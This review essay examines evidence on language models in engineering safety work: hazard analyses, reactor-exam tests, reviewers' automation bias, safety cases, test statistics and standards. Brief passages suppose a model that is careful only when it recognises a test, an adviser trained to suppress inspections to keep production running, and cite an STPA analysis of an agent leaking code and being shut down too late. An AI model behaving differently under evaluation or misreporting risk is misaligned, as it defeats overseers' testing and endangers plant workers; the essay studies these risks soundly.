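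The models also dismissed real hazards, answering QM in 14.9% of the cases where the engineers had assigned level A, B or C. That figure rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Yet most of the models became more accurate overall, and Qwen3.5-122B went from 24% to 53%, the highest accuracy in the study. QM is a common answer in these data, so a model can probably raise its accuracy by dismissing more hazards. A developer who compared the two prompts on accuracy alone could easily have chosen the more dangerous one.

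Other errors overstated the risk. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down from 40 kilometres per hour. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and assigned level B, while the model rated avoidance as unlikely and assigned level D. Such excessive caution costs money and can divert attention from worse hazards, but it doesn't leave people unprotected.

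Part of the disagreement may come from the task. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, but they were reviewing existing analyses. Teams writing analyses from scratch might agree less often, especially about how easily a driver could react. In one example, Wu and colleagues also fault a model for not mentioning that a road ran downhill, which is debatable because the printed scenario does not mention a slope.

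Process plants use a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each part of a plant and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models from the GPT-4o generation write whole studies from a plant diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote were valid.

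The safeguards the models suggested were also mostly procedures, such as telling an operator to check a gauge. Process engineers generally prefer equipment, such as a relief valve, that works without anyone having to remember to act.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second systems-based method on their own. The models produced a lot of information quickly but did not use systems thinking or follow up on their earlier output, although each step of STPA builds on the one before.

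Other researchers report better results. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, found that models could complete STPA tasks with high accuracy, using analyses that engineers and researchers had built for real systems. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT alone too unreliable, but concluded that it might outperform human experts if its collaboration with people were carefully designed. These findings are compatible with the failures above because completing one step of an analysis that people have structured is much easier than producing the whole analysis alone. Tetteh and colleagues' tool also gives the model a structure, by making it fill in fixed entries.

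### Specialists, general models and retrieval

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) measured how much training and retrieval each contribute. It tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that fits on one workstation, on 14 papers from the general-knowledge part of the US reactor operator exam, which has a pass mark of 80%.

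| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With retrieval | 62.3% to 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 77.6% to 79.8% | 5 to 8 of 14 |

The ranges cover two ways of dividing the reference handbooks into passages. Fine-tuning helped more than retrieval, which added only two to four points to the fine-tuned model. The improvement may be slightly exaggerated because the training questions came from the official question bank that also supplies most of the exam. Hwang and colleagues removed exact matches, but reworded versions of some exam questions could remain.

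Fine-tuning raised the model's score on text questions from 47% to 78%, but lowered its score on questions with a diagram from 71% to 65%. On one exam paper, the best version scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, while the original model scored close to its own average. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training data covered some of that paper's topics poorly. They warn that a specialised assistant may seem just as confident when it reaches such a gap.

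The study did not include a leading general model, because plants often cannot send documents to an outside company. The results therefore show that a small model benefits from specialisation, but not that it would beat the best general models.

In DiagnosticIQ, a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned only on questions about air-handling units improved from 67% to 80% on other equipment. Its average across equipment types reached 72.1%, but this cannot be compared directly with the leader's 73.6% because the test conditions evidently differed. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 62% in this experiment, whereas a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 46% in the main ranking.

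Reliable documents can matter more than which kind of model is used. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified data on how the grids were connected, its score on those questions rose from 70% to 97.5%. The data corrected 11 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Most of these questions concerned standard test grids, which a model might have memorised, but it could not have memorised a private plant's wiring. The researchers supplied the right data themselves, whereas a retrieval system would first have to find it, so 97.5% is closer to a best case.

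For questions about a plant's own equipment, it therefore makes sense to give a strong general model good documents before paying for specialised training. Training is easier to justify when the model must be small enough to run on site, or when the task requires a skill that no document contains.

### Right once and right every time

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer again. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, the chance that it answers a question correctly ten times in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. If it always gets the same 3% of questions wrong, it will answer the other 97% correctly every time. Repeating a question exposes only random errors, as with the wind-turbine monitor described earlier.

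*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. They could solve every family when given four attempts, so they mostly failed at things they were able to do.

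These questions do not involve engineering, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. These failures are still relevant to a plant because engineers constantly work from gauges, photographs and drawings.

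De Silva and colleagues found a similar result on engineering questions with ten options when they changed the wording and the order of the options without changing the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right both times on only 51% of the questions, although it scored 60% before the changes and 58% after them. About one in seven of its correct answers became wrong, but its score fell only slightly because it also answered some questions correctly that it had previously got wrong. No other model was more consistent. Two technicians who describe the same fault in different words could therefore receive different advice, even from a model whose overall score barely changes.

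### When a wrong answer reaches real work

None of these tests tracked what happened when an answer was used in a plant. Incident reports can do that if they separate confirmed harm from near misses. Harm is confirmed if an investigation traces an injury or damage to a model's output. In a near miss, a person or system stops the error before it causes harm. For example, a reviewer might notice that a draft gives a safety limit as part of the normal operating range. Everstar's licensing tool needed to improve at distinguishing the two.

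Confirming the cause can require a lot of evidence, even with conventional software. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank during a test before installation at sea. Investigators found that a computer analysis had underestimated the shear stress in some of the base's walls by almost half. They could establish this because engineers were able to repeat the analysis and compare it with a better one. If an engineer consults a language model and doesn't save the conversation, an investigator may have nothing to repeat. Asking the model again could produce a different answer, or the supplier may have replaced the model.

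Under-reporting could hide both harm and near misses. A reviewer who corrects a wrong figure in a draft has little reason to file a report. If the figure does cause an accident, investigators may record an engineer's calculation error without asking where the figure came from. Staff may also hide their use of a tool their employer prohibits. Some effects would take years to appear, as when a bearing fails early because a model recommended the wrong grease.

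Reports can also exaggerate a model's role. If a technician consulted a chatbot shortly before an accident, people may blame the chatbot even if the technician ignored its advice. Confidential schemes such as CROSS, which collects safety concerns from structural engineers, can reveal new kinds of error. But voluntary reports cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how often engineers used a model without trouble.

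### Data that would settle the question

In a useful study, several plants would log every question their staff asked a model over a year, and researchers would draw a random sample. They would put each question to the specialised model, the best available general model and an engineer working alone, and give all three the same documents. Both models would also answer without documents, to show what retrieval adds. Researchers would ask each model every question several times and in several wordings.

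Practising engineers would grade the answers without knowing where they came from. They would record the type of error and the worst realistic consequence if someone acted on it: nothing, wasted work, damaged equipment or injury. They would also need to grade omissions, so they would list the important hazards before reading any answers. If 1% of 3,000 answers were dangerous, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.7% and 1.4%. That range is narrow enough for a plant to estimate how many dangerous answers its safeguards must catch.

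The researchers would then trace the dangerous answers that staff had originally received and count how many reached a draft, a signed document and the equipment. For rare accidents, regulators could add a question to existing incident forms about whether an AI system supplied any of the information. Companies would also have to report how often they use such systems, because ten incidents in 1,000 uses call for a very different response from ten in a million.

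## Do engineers catch the model's mistakes?

Most plans for using these models rely on an engineer to notice a dangerous answer before anyone acts on it. Reviewers catch many errors, but in several experiments they missed about half, and some abandoned a correct judgement because a machine gave a different answer.

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when a technician replaces an undamaged bearing because the model diagnosed it as faulty, although the vibration readings point to the shaft. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the technician never inspects the shaft because the model's report mentions only bearings.

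Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes simulator studies from the 1990s in which pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted other evidence in the cockpit. Some shut down an engine because of a false alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. An engineer's promise to check a model's work is therefore weak evidence that they will do so.

Most of this research concerns decisions made in seconds or minutes, whereas a nuclear safety review can last months. Stein points out that the extra time lets reviewers check more, but also lets them get used to a tool that is usually right.

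### Tests with engineering students and pilots

No published trial appears to have measured how many planted errors practising safety engineers find in a language model's drafts. The closest studies used engineering students.

In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) gave students in a power engineering course flawed ChatGPT solutions and asked them to find the errors. The 2023 solution, from GPT-4, had nearly a dozen significant errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of the 28 students found all or nearly all of them. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 made only three errors on a similar problem, but just 11 of 30 students found all three, and seven found none. The 2025 class found 50 of a possible 90 errors (56%).

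The problems and the students differed between the two years, so the comparison doesn't prove that better models make review harder. But Talkington and Molzahn think newer models often make the same conceptual mistakes as students, which could make those mistakes harder for students to catch. One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and did not know how to proceed.

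*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) reports much better detection. In the study, 38 students judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic physics questions, two of them wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so they were more often too suspicious than too trusting. Students who used AI more often did worse, but a correlation among 38 people can't show that AI use was the cause.

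The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Deutsch and Oca's students judged whether a single multiple-choice answer was right, while Talkington and Molzahn's had to find each fault in a long argument, which is closer to reviewing an engineering document. Both groups also knew they were looking for errors, whereas an engineer who has found the last forty drafts sound has less reason to expect one.

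*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, tested 23 pilots in a flight simulator. Eleven had access to a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, that could retrieve passages from the aircraft's manuals. By the second flight, a take-off from a hot mountain airport, nine of the eleven had stopped using it. The other two asked about the wing flaps and got advice that suits most training aircraft but was wrong for this one. Both crashed, but so did five of the nine who ignored the chatbot, so the bad advice may not have caused the two crashes. It did confirm a mistaken belief that most of the pilots already held.

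The remaining pilots had a purpose-built aid that gave short, unprompted warnings based on past accidents, and all of them cleared the mountains. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, such an aid can help a pilot who does not know what to ask.

### When the model writes the first list

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA. But that figure doesn't show how many hazards both the model and the expert missed.

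Siddique's own paper presents a theory of how a model's list of hazards can narrow an engineer's search. In this theory, the engineer adopts the model's way of dividing up the problem, spends time verifying the listed hazards instead of looking for others, and doubts any finding the model did not make. Managers may also shorten the analysis after seeing a draft appear in minutes. Siddique argues that these effects multiply one another.

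Suppose a model finds 60% of a system's hazards and an engineer working alone finds 70%. If they work separately, find hazards independently and then combine their lists, together they find

1 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 88%.

Now suppose the engineer reads the model's list first, and each of the three effects on the engineer's thinking cuts the chance of finding a hazard that the model missed by 30%. That chance falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.7³ = 24%, and the combined result is

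0.6 + (0.4 × 0.24) = 69.6%.

The engineer would have done slightly better without the model. These figures are invented, and Siddique's figures for how engineers divide their effort are estimates rather than measurements.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found a similar pattern in programming. In its experiment, 29 developers looked for planted defects in small programs. Some started from a review by GPT-4, which on average had found 42% of the defects. These developers finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had found half of the defects GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%. Instead, they mostly focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on.

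The defects that GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find, which would explain part of the shortfall. Still, the result probably applies to hazard analysis better than most results do, because both tasks involve searching for problems that nobody has listed.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Medicine has the best-controlled trials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

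Only half of the recommendations were wrong, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience gave only partial protection against these errors. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

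Other results are milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), and from wrong to right in only 29. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI's advice was right or the first judgement was already wrong, so the 7% understates how often pathologists abandoned a right judgement when the advice was wrong.

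Evidence from ordinary practice also conflicts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help, which suggests those with help weren't simply copying the chatbot. But *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

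These trials are good evidence that trained professionals follow wrong advice, but their percentages don't transfer directly to a plant. Unlike the physicians in these trials, an engineer can often inspect the equipment or ask a colleague. But checking one number in a safety report may take days, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

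### A better model and a more trusting reviewer

Suppose a model's draft has 20 errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving four. A better model makes only eight errors, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches half, again leaving four. If E is the number of errors and d is the share that the reviewer catches, then

errors left = E × (1 − d).

The better model has not made the document safer. It might still save time, but if the plant uses that time to produce three times as many drafts, 12 errors will get through instead of four.

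This would probably look like progress in the plant's records, because the reviewer's corrections fall from 16 per draft to four. But four corrections could mean that the reviewer found four errors out of five or four out of 40, so a plant that counts only corrections cannot tell whether the model is good or the reviewer is inattentive.

The four remaining errors may also be more dangerous than before, if the better model has stopped making obvious mistakes and now makes mostly subtle ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately altered. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Even a small error can be dangerous in engineering, where a 5% error in a pressure limit is easy to miss and could be fatal.

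The better model would still leave fewer errors if the reviewer caught more than half of its errors. A plant can measure whether its reviewers do this.

### What changes the detection rate

The most common recommendation is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the model's. Stein would require this for safety-significant findings, where the risk of missing an error justifies the extra effort. The evidence is mixed. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial that year found that physicians diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after making their own diagnosis.

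People who decide before seeing a model's answer can still change their minds afterwards. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answers with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

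The case for having engineers list possible causes before they see the model's answer is stronger for omissions, because an engineer may already have listed the cause that the model leaves out. The list also gives the plant a record of how often the model's answer led an engineer to change a right judgement to a wrong one.

Linked sources both helped and harmed the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. When they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no such support. The physicians judged the support themselves, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible. Even so, the result is a concern for nuclear tools such as NIVA, whose citations are meant to help staff catch mistakes.

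Explanations have helped less. Stein describes a large randomised study in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance. An engineering tool with effects of this size would do more harm than good if more than roughly 20% to 28% of its advice was wrong.

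Visible warnings of doubt have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The rating was the average of three other language models' assessments, so it could be green for an error that all three shared.

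*Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave users who over-trusted the model an argument for a different answer. This cut their over-reliance from 56.4% to 42.4%, which is useful, but the remaining rate is still high.

Adding a second reviewer may not catch more of the model's mistakes. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that the other has checked. In the same research, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, so each reviewer should have a named set of claims to verify.

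If two reviewers work separately, a plant can also estimate how many errors both missed. If each finds four errors and two of these are the same, each found half of the errors the other found. That suggests each reviewer catches about 50% of all errors, and that there are about 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 in total. They have found six different errors between them, so about two remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same subtle errors, as they might after reading the same persuasive draft.

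Inserting errors on purpose measures detection more directly. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine. Stein recommends similar blind tests for AI-assisted reviews and treats a falling detection rate as an early warning. With 40 inserted errors, a plant could normally measure a true detection rate of 80% to within about 12 percentage points. The errors would have to include omissions as well as wrong figures, and the plant would have to correct them all before anyone used the document.

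Working conditions also affect how people handle a model's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists switched to a wrong answer, but it appeared to make their errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A plant that requires a written justification for rejecting the model's advice, but not for accepting it, is therefore encouraging people to accept it.

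Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Stein recommends doing some reviews without AI to keep in practice, and notes that pilots are better prepared by experiencing automation failures staged in training than by warnings alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Nobody appears to have followed engineers for years to see whether using language models weakens their skills.

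### Checking a model and checking a junior engineer

Many engineers would say that a model is one more source of unreliable drafts, and that the existing system for checking drafts will catch its errors. In that system, licensed engineers find junior engineers' mistakes through independent verification. US nuclear rules allow the checker to review the design, repeat the calculation by another method or run a test.

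This defence works well when engineers verify a draft against the evidence. An engineer who recalculates a beam's load from the drawings will catch a wrong figure no matter who wrote it. The defence is much weaker when the engineer only reads the draft and decides that it seems reasonable, because a model's drafts differ from a junior's in ways that affect how a reader judges them.

One difference is that a junior engineer might produce two calculations a week, while a model can produce fifty in an afternoon. If the plant doesn't hire more checkers, each calculation gets less attention.

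Junior engineers also tend to show where they are unsure. They ask questions, leave gaps or write clumsily about the parts they did not understand, and an experienced checker looks there first. A model can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. The checker also learns over the years that one junior is careless with units and another forgets load cases, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the new one may have different weaknesses.

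The most serious difference is that one model can repeat the same mistake in every document at a plant, and if the checker also consults that model, the check is no longer independent. Separate models used as automated checkers can also share a weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

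*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that a model's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. A model does not get tired, so even a mediocre one could catch what a tired engineer misses. That is plausible for slips, but the case of Talkington and Molzahn's students suggests that people and models can share misconceptions. The argument also supports having the model check the engineer's analysis more than it supports having the engineer check the model's.

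### A trial that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would randomly assign practising engineers to four groups. One group would analyse each case alone. Another would review a model's draft, and a third would write down its own conclusions before reviewing the same draft. The fourth would review that draft believing a junior colleague wrote it, which would test whether engineers treat a model's work differently from a colleague's. Because the text would be the same, testing the effect of fluency would require a further comparison with drafts written by real juniors.

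The cases would include repair plans, calculations and hazard analyses, all from real plants where someone later established the right answer. Researchers would insert wrong limits into the model's drafts and delete hazards from them, but would also keep some of the model's own errors, which may be harder to spot than invented ones. Most drafts would be sound, as they would be in a plant, and the engineers would work with the tool for several weeks before the first inserted error, so that the trial doesn't measure the alertness of people who expect a test.

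The main outcome would be the number of dangerous errors left in the final documents, with bad advice and omissions counted separately. Researchers would also record how long engineers took and how many correct statements they wrongly rejected. With 50 engineers in each group and six planted errors per engineer, the trial could usually detect a drop from 80% to 65% in the share of errors caught. Repeating it with the same engineers a year later would show whether they had become less vigilant.

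Finding 200 engineers would be expensive, but students could reduce the cost by helping refine the cases before engineers took part. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly developed its method for research on control-room tasks in three large experiments with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

If engineers who reviewed the model's drafts left more dangerous errors than engineers who worked alone, a plant should not count an engineer's approval as a safeguard for that kind of work. If the difference disappeared when reviewers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the draft, the plant could keep the model and require that step, provided managers allowed time for it.

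## Can a specialised model be shown to be safe enough?

Before using a specialised model, the company running a plant has to convince somebody else, such as a regulator or an insurer, that the arrangement is safe enough. This applies to all four proposals. A company that trains a model on engineers' judgement must show that the training worked, and one that relies on safeguards or approval must show that they stop enough errors. Even a company that excludes the model from safety decisions must show that the model's output doesn't influence those decisions indirectly.

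### Building a safety case

Engineers usually use a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case links evidence to a claim through an argument that holds only in a stated context. For example, test evidence that a fuel valve closes in three seconds supports a safety claim only with an argument that the pressure cannot reach a dangerous level in that time, and only if the valve in use is no more worn than the one tested.

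Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims below it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does this for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in words. Separate branches have to show that the model rejects unsuitable instructions and that it accepts suitable ones. A maintenance model needs both branches, because refusing legitimate work can also be dangerous.

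Suppose a company wants a model to advise it on which pumps to inspect. About 100 serious pump faults develop each year across its plants. The main claim is that fewer than one a year will go unnoticed until it endangers somebody. This claim applies to one version of the model, the present pumps and sensors, and a fixed schedule for testing protective equipment. The percentages below are invented.

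| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser recognises the fault | Old cases in which someone opened the pump and found the cause | 98% |
| Having recognised it, the adviser recommends an inspection, even if production is behind (this step depends on alignment) | Matched cases with and without pressure from a manager | 99% |
| If the adviser recommends nothing, an engineer notices the fault anyway | Blind trials with faults left out of the advice | 50% |
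| If everyone misses the fault, a temperature switch stops the pump in time | Scheduled tests of the switch | 90% |

The expected number of dangerous faults a year is

100 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.99) × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15,

or about one every seven years. Now suppose that the adviser recommends an inspection for only 70% of the faults it recognises, because its training rewarded it for keeping pumps running. The result rises to 1.57 a year and the main claim is false, although the adviser is as good at recognising faults as before.

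Improving the switch is a good solution for faults that heat the pump. If the switch worked 99% of the time, the figure would fall to 0.16 even with the misaligned adviser. But a cracked shaft may give the switch nothing to detect, so the safety case for that fault still depends on the model's alignment.

The table also includes only failures that somebody thought of. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that nobody can be highly confident in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasts but describe no such method. Mylius applies STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to an AI agent that could leak a company's code. The analysis covers the agent and the people and software around it. The unsafe actions it identifies include a team shutting the agent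 down too late and a human auditor reporting that malicious work is trustworthy.

The same search would find gaps in the pump case. The table doesn't cover what happens if the supplier updates the adviser before the company has retested it, or if a planner closes the waiting alerts while the adviser is offline. Mylius demonstrates the method on a single scenario, but also cites a pilot at Google. Two engineers there, working part-time for five months, found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA produces no probabilities, so it can show that the table is incomplete but can't justify the 99% in the alignment step.

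### How many tests are enough?

Testing can put a limit on a failure rate. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance that it gives none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A company that sees no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such answers is below 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 tests with no dangerous answers. One dangerous answer among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1 in 630.

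IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives an idea of what rates engineers expect. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the limits for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed | Tests without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
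| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

For functions that work continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without failure. Demonstrating SIL 4 would take 34,000 years. Developers can shorten this by running many copies or simulations at once, but simulations introduce their own errors.

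Passing 3,000 tests would not by itself earn a model SIL 3. A software fault recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do, so the standard also controls how developers specify, write and check software. Nobody writes a large model's behaviour line by line, so many of those controls cannot be applied to it. In addition, most specialised models give advice rather than perform a safety function, so the table is only a guide to scale.

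A model that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 2,000, half the target of 1 in 1,000, it still has a 78% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 3,000 tests. To have a 90% chance of giving none, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A company can allow for this by running more tests and accepting a few failures, provided it decides both numbers in advance.

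Grading also takes time. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each answer would need 500 hours to grade 3,000 tests and about three working years to grade 30,000.

### Why a clean test record can mislead

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the questions the model will face in use. Suppose 2% of a plant's questions concern unusual faults, and the model gives dangerous answers to a tenth of these and to nothing else, so its true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 500. If the developers take their tests from old records in which only one question in 1,000 concerns an unusual fault, the model has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a dangerous answer. The company would then claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is twice that.

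The tests must also be independent. If developers write ten versions of each of 300 questions, and the model tends to fail all ten or none, they have closer to 300 independent tests than 3,000, and the bound rises towards 1 in 100. If careless graders recognise only half of the dangerous answers, the true bound is double the calculated one.

An update can invalidate the whole result, because the bound applies to the version the company tested, with the same instructions and the same documents to search. Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning can shift a model's safety scores, so a supplier can't assume that a small update is harmless. Rerunning the old questions can reveal new faults, but if developers have corrected the model's answers to those questions, a second run without failures is weak evidence of how it will answer others. A plant whose supplier updates the model every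 three months would need 3,000 fresh tests each time to keep the same claim.

The most serious problem arises if the model behaves differently during testing, because the company needs to know how often it fails in use. If the model is careful only when it recognises a test, even a million test answers without a failure would not reveal the difference. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

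A maintenance model could behave differently in tests and in use even if it cannot detect that it is being tested. Test questions usually come in full sentences with every reading supplied, while a technician on a night shift may type "P-203 noisy again, ok till Friday?" The model could answer the technician less carefully simply because every careful answer in its training examples followed a carefully written question.

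The best remedy is to run the model on real questions for a while without showing anyone its answers. A company that handles 50,000 questions a year would collect 3,000 in about three weeks. Using real questions avoids unrealistic wording and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. However, engineers may not learn for months whether the model was right that a pump was sound, and three weeks may not include a single rare fault. The company would still need a separate test set of rare hazards, with its own failure rate.

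### What the standards cover

Engineers can't yet show that a specialised model is safe enough by citing a standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, AI in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Britain's standards body still listed it as current in August 2026.

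Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a new project in May 2024 and was still developing it in early 2025. It is unclear whether they had published it by late 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the planned scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. "Verify" arguably covers a model whose analysis determines whether a relief valve needs a test, so the specification might apply to such a model even if the plant calls it a maintenance tool.

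In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must give a structured argument that the AI parts of a vehicle are safe, and continue monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. The specification is provisional, and ISO must review it within three years. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the system's operating conditions and show that their data cover them. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

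IEC 61508 itself is much more restrictive, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. None of these documents appears to set a test that a large language model could pass to qualify for a safety function. A company can use them to organise its case, but it must still persuade a regulator that the evidence is sufficient.

### Looking inside the model

If tests can't rule out rare failures, engineers might instead examine how the model works. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried this with a model for boiling water reactors. Lee used GPT-4o to write 1,304 questions and answers from official documents, then used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on four-fifths of them.

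Lee compared the original and fine-tuned models in one of the final layers and picked the six neurons whose average activity had changed most. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes while producing an answer. Fine-tuning had raised the average for five of the neurons and lowered it for the sixth. Lee then set all six to zero while the model answered the remaining questions.

The measure was BLEU, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning had raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Silencing the neurons one at a time made no clear difference in most cases, and in one case slightly improved the score. Lee concludes that the model's expertise lies in a circuit of neurons working together.

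Silencing the six neurons changed the answers in ways an engineer would care about. The fine-tuned model's answer to a question about a plant losing all its AC power described which steam-driven systems would keep the reactor supplied with water. With the neurons silenced, its answer mentioned only the loss of power and that the reactor would shut down.

Lee presents the method as a route to "nuclear-grade" assurance. A plant could record the normal activity of important neurons when it approves a model and investigate if that activity later changes. This could be a useful alarm, but the study is far from showing that it would work. Silencing the six neurons Lee identified removed only about 9% of the improvement from fine-tuning, so most of the improvement lies elsewhere in the model. Lee reports no comparison with six randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear whether these six are special.

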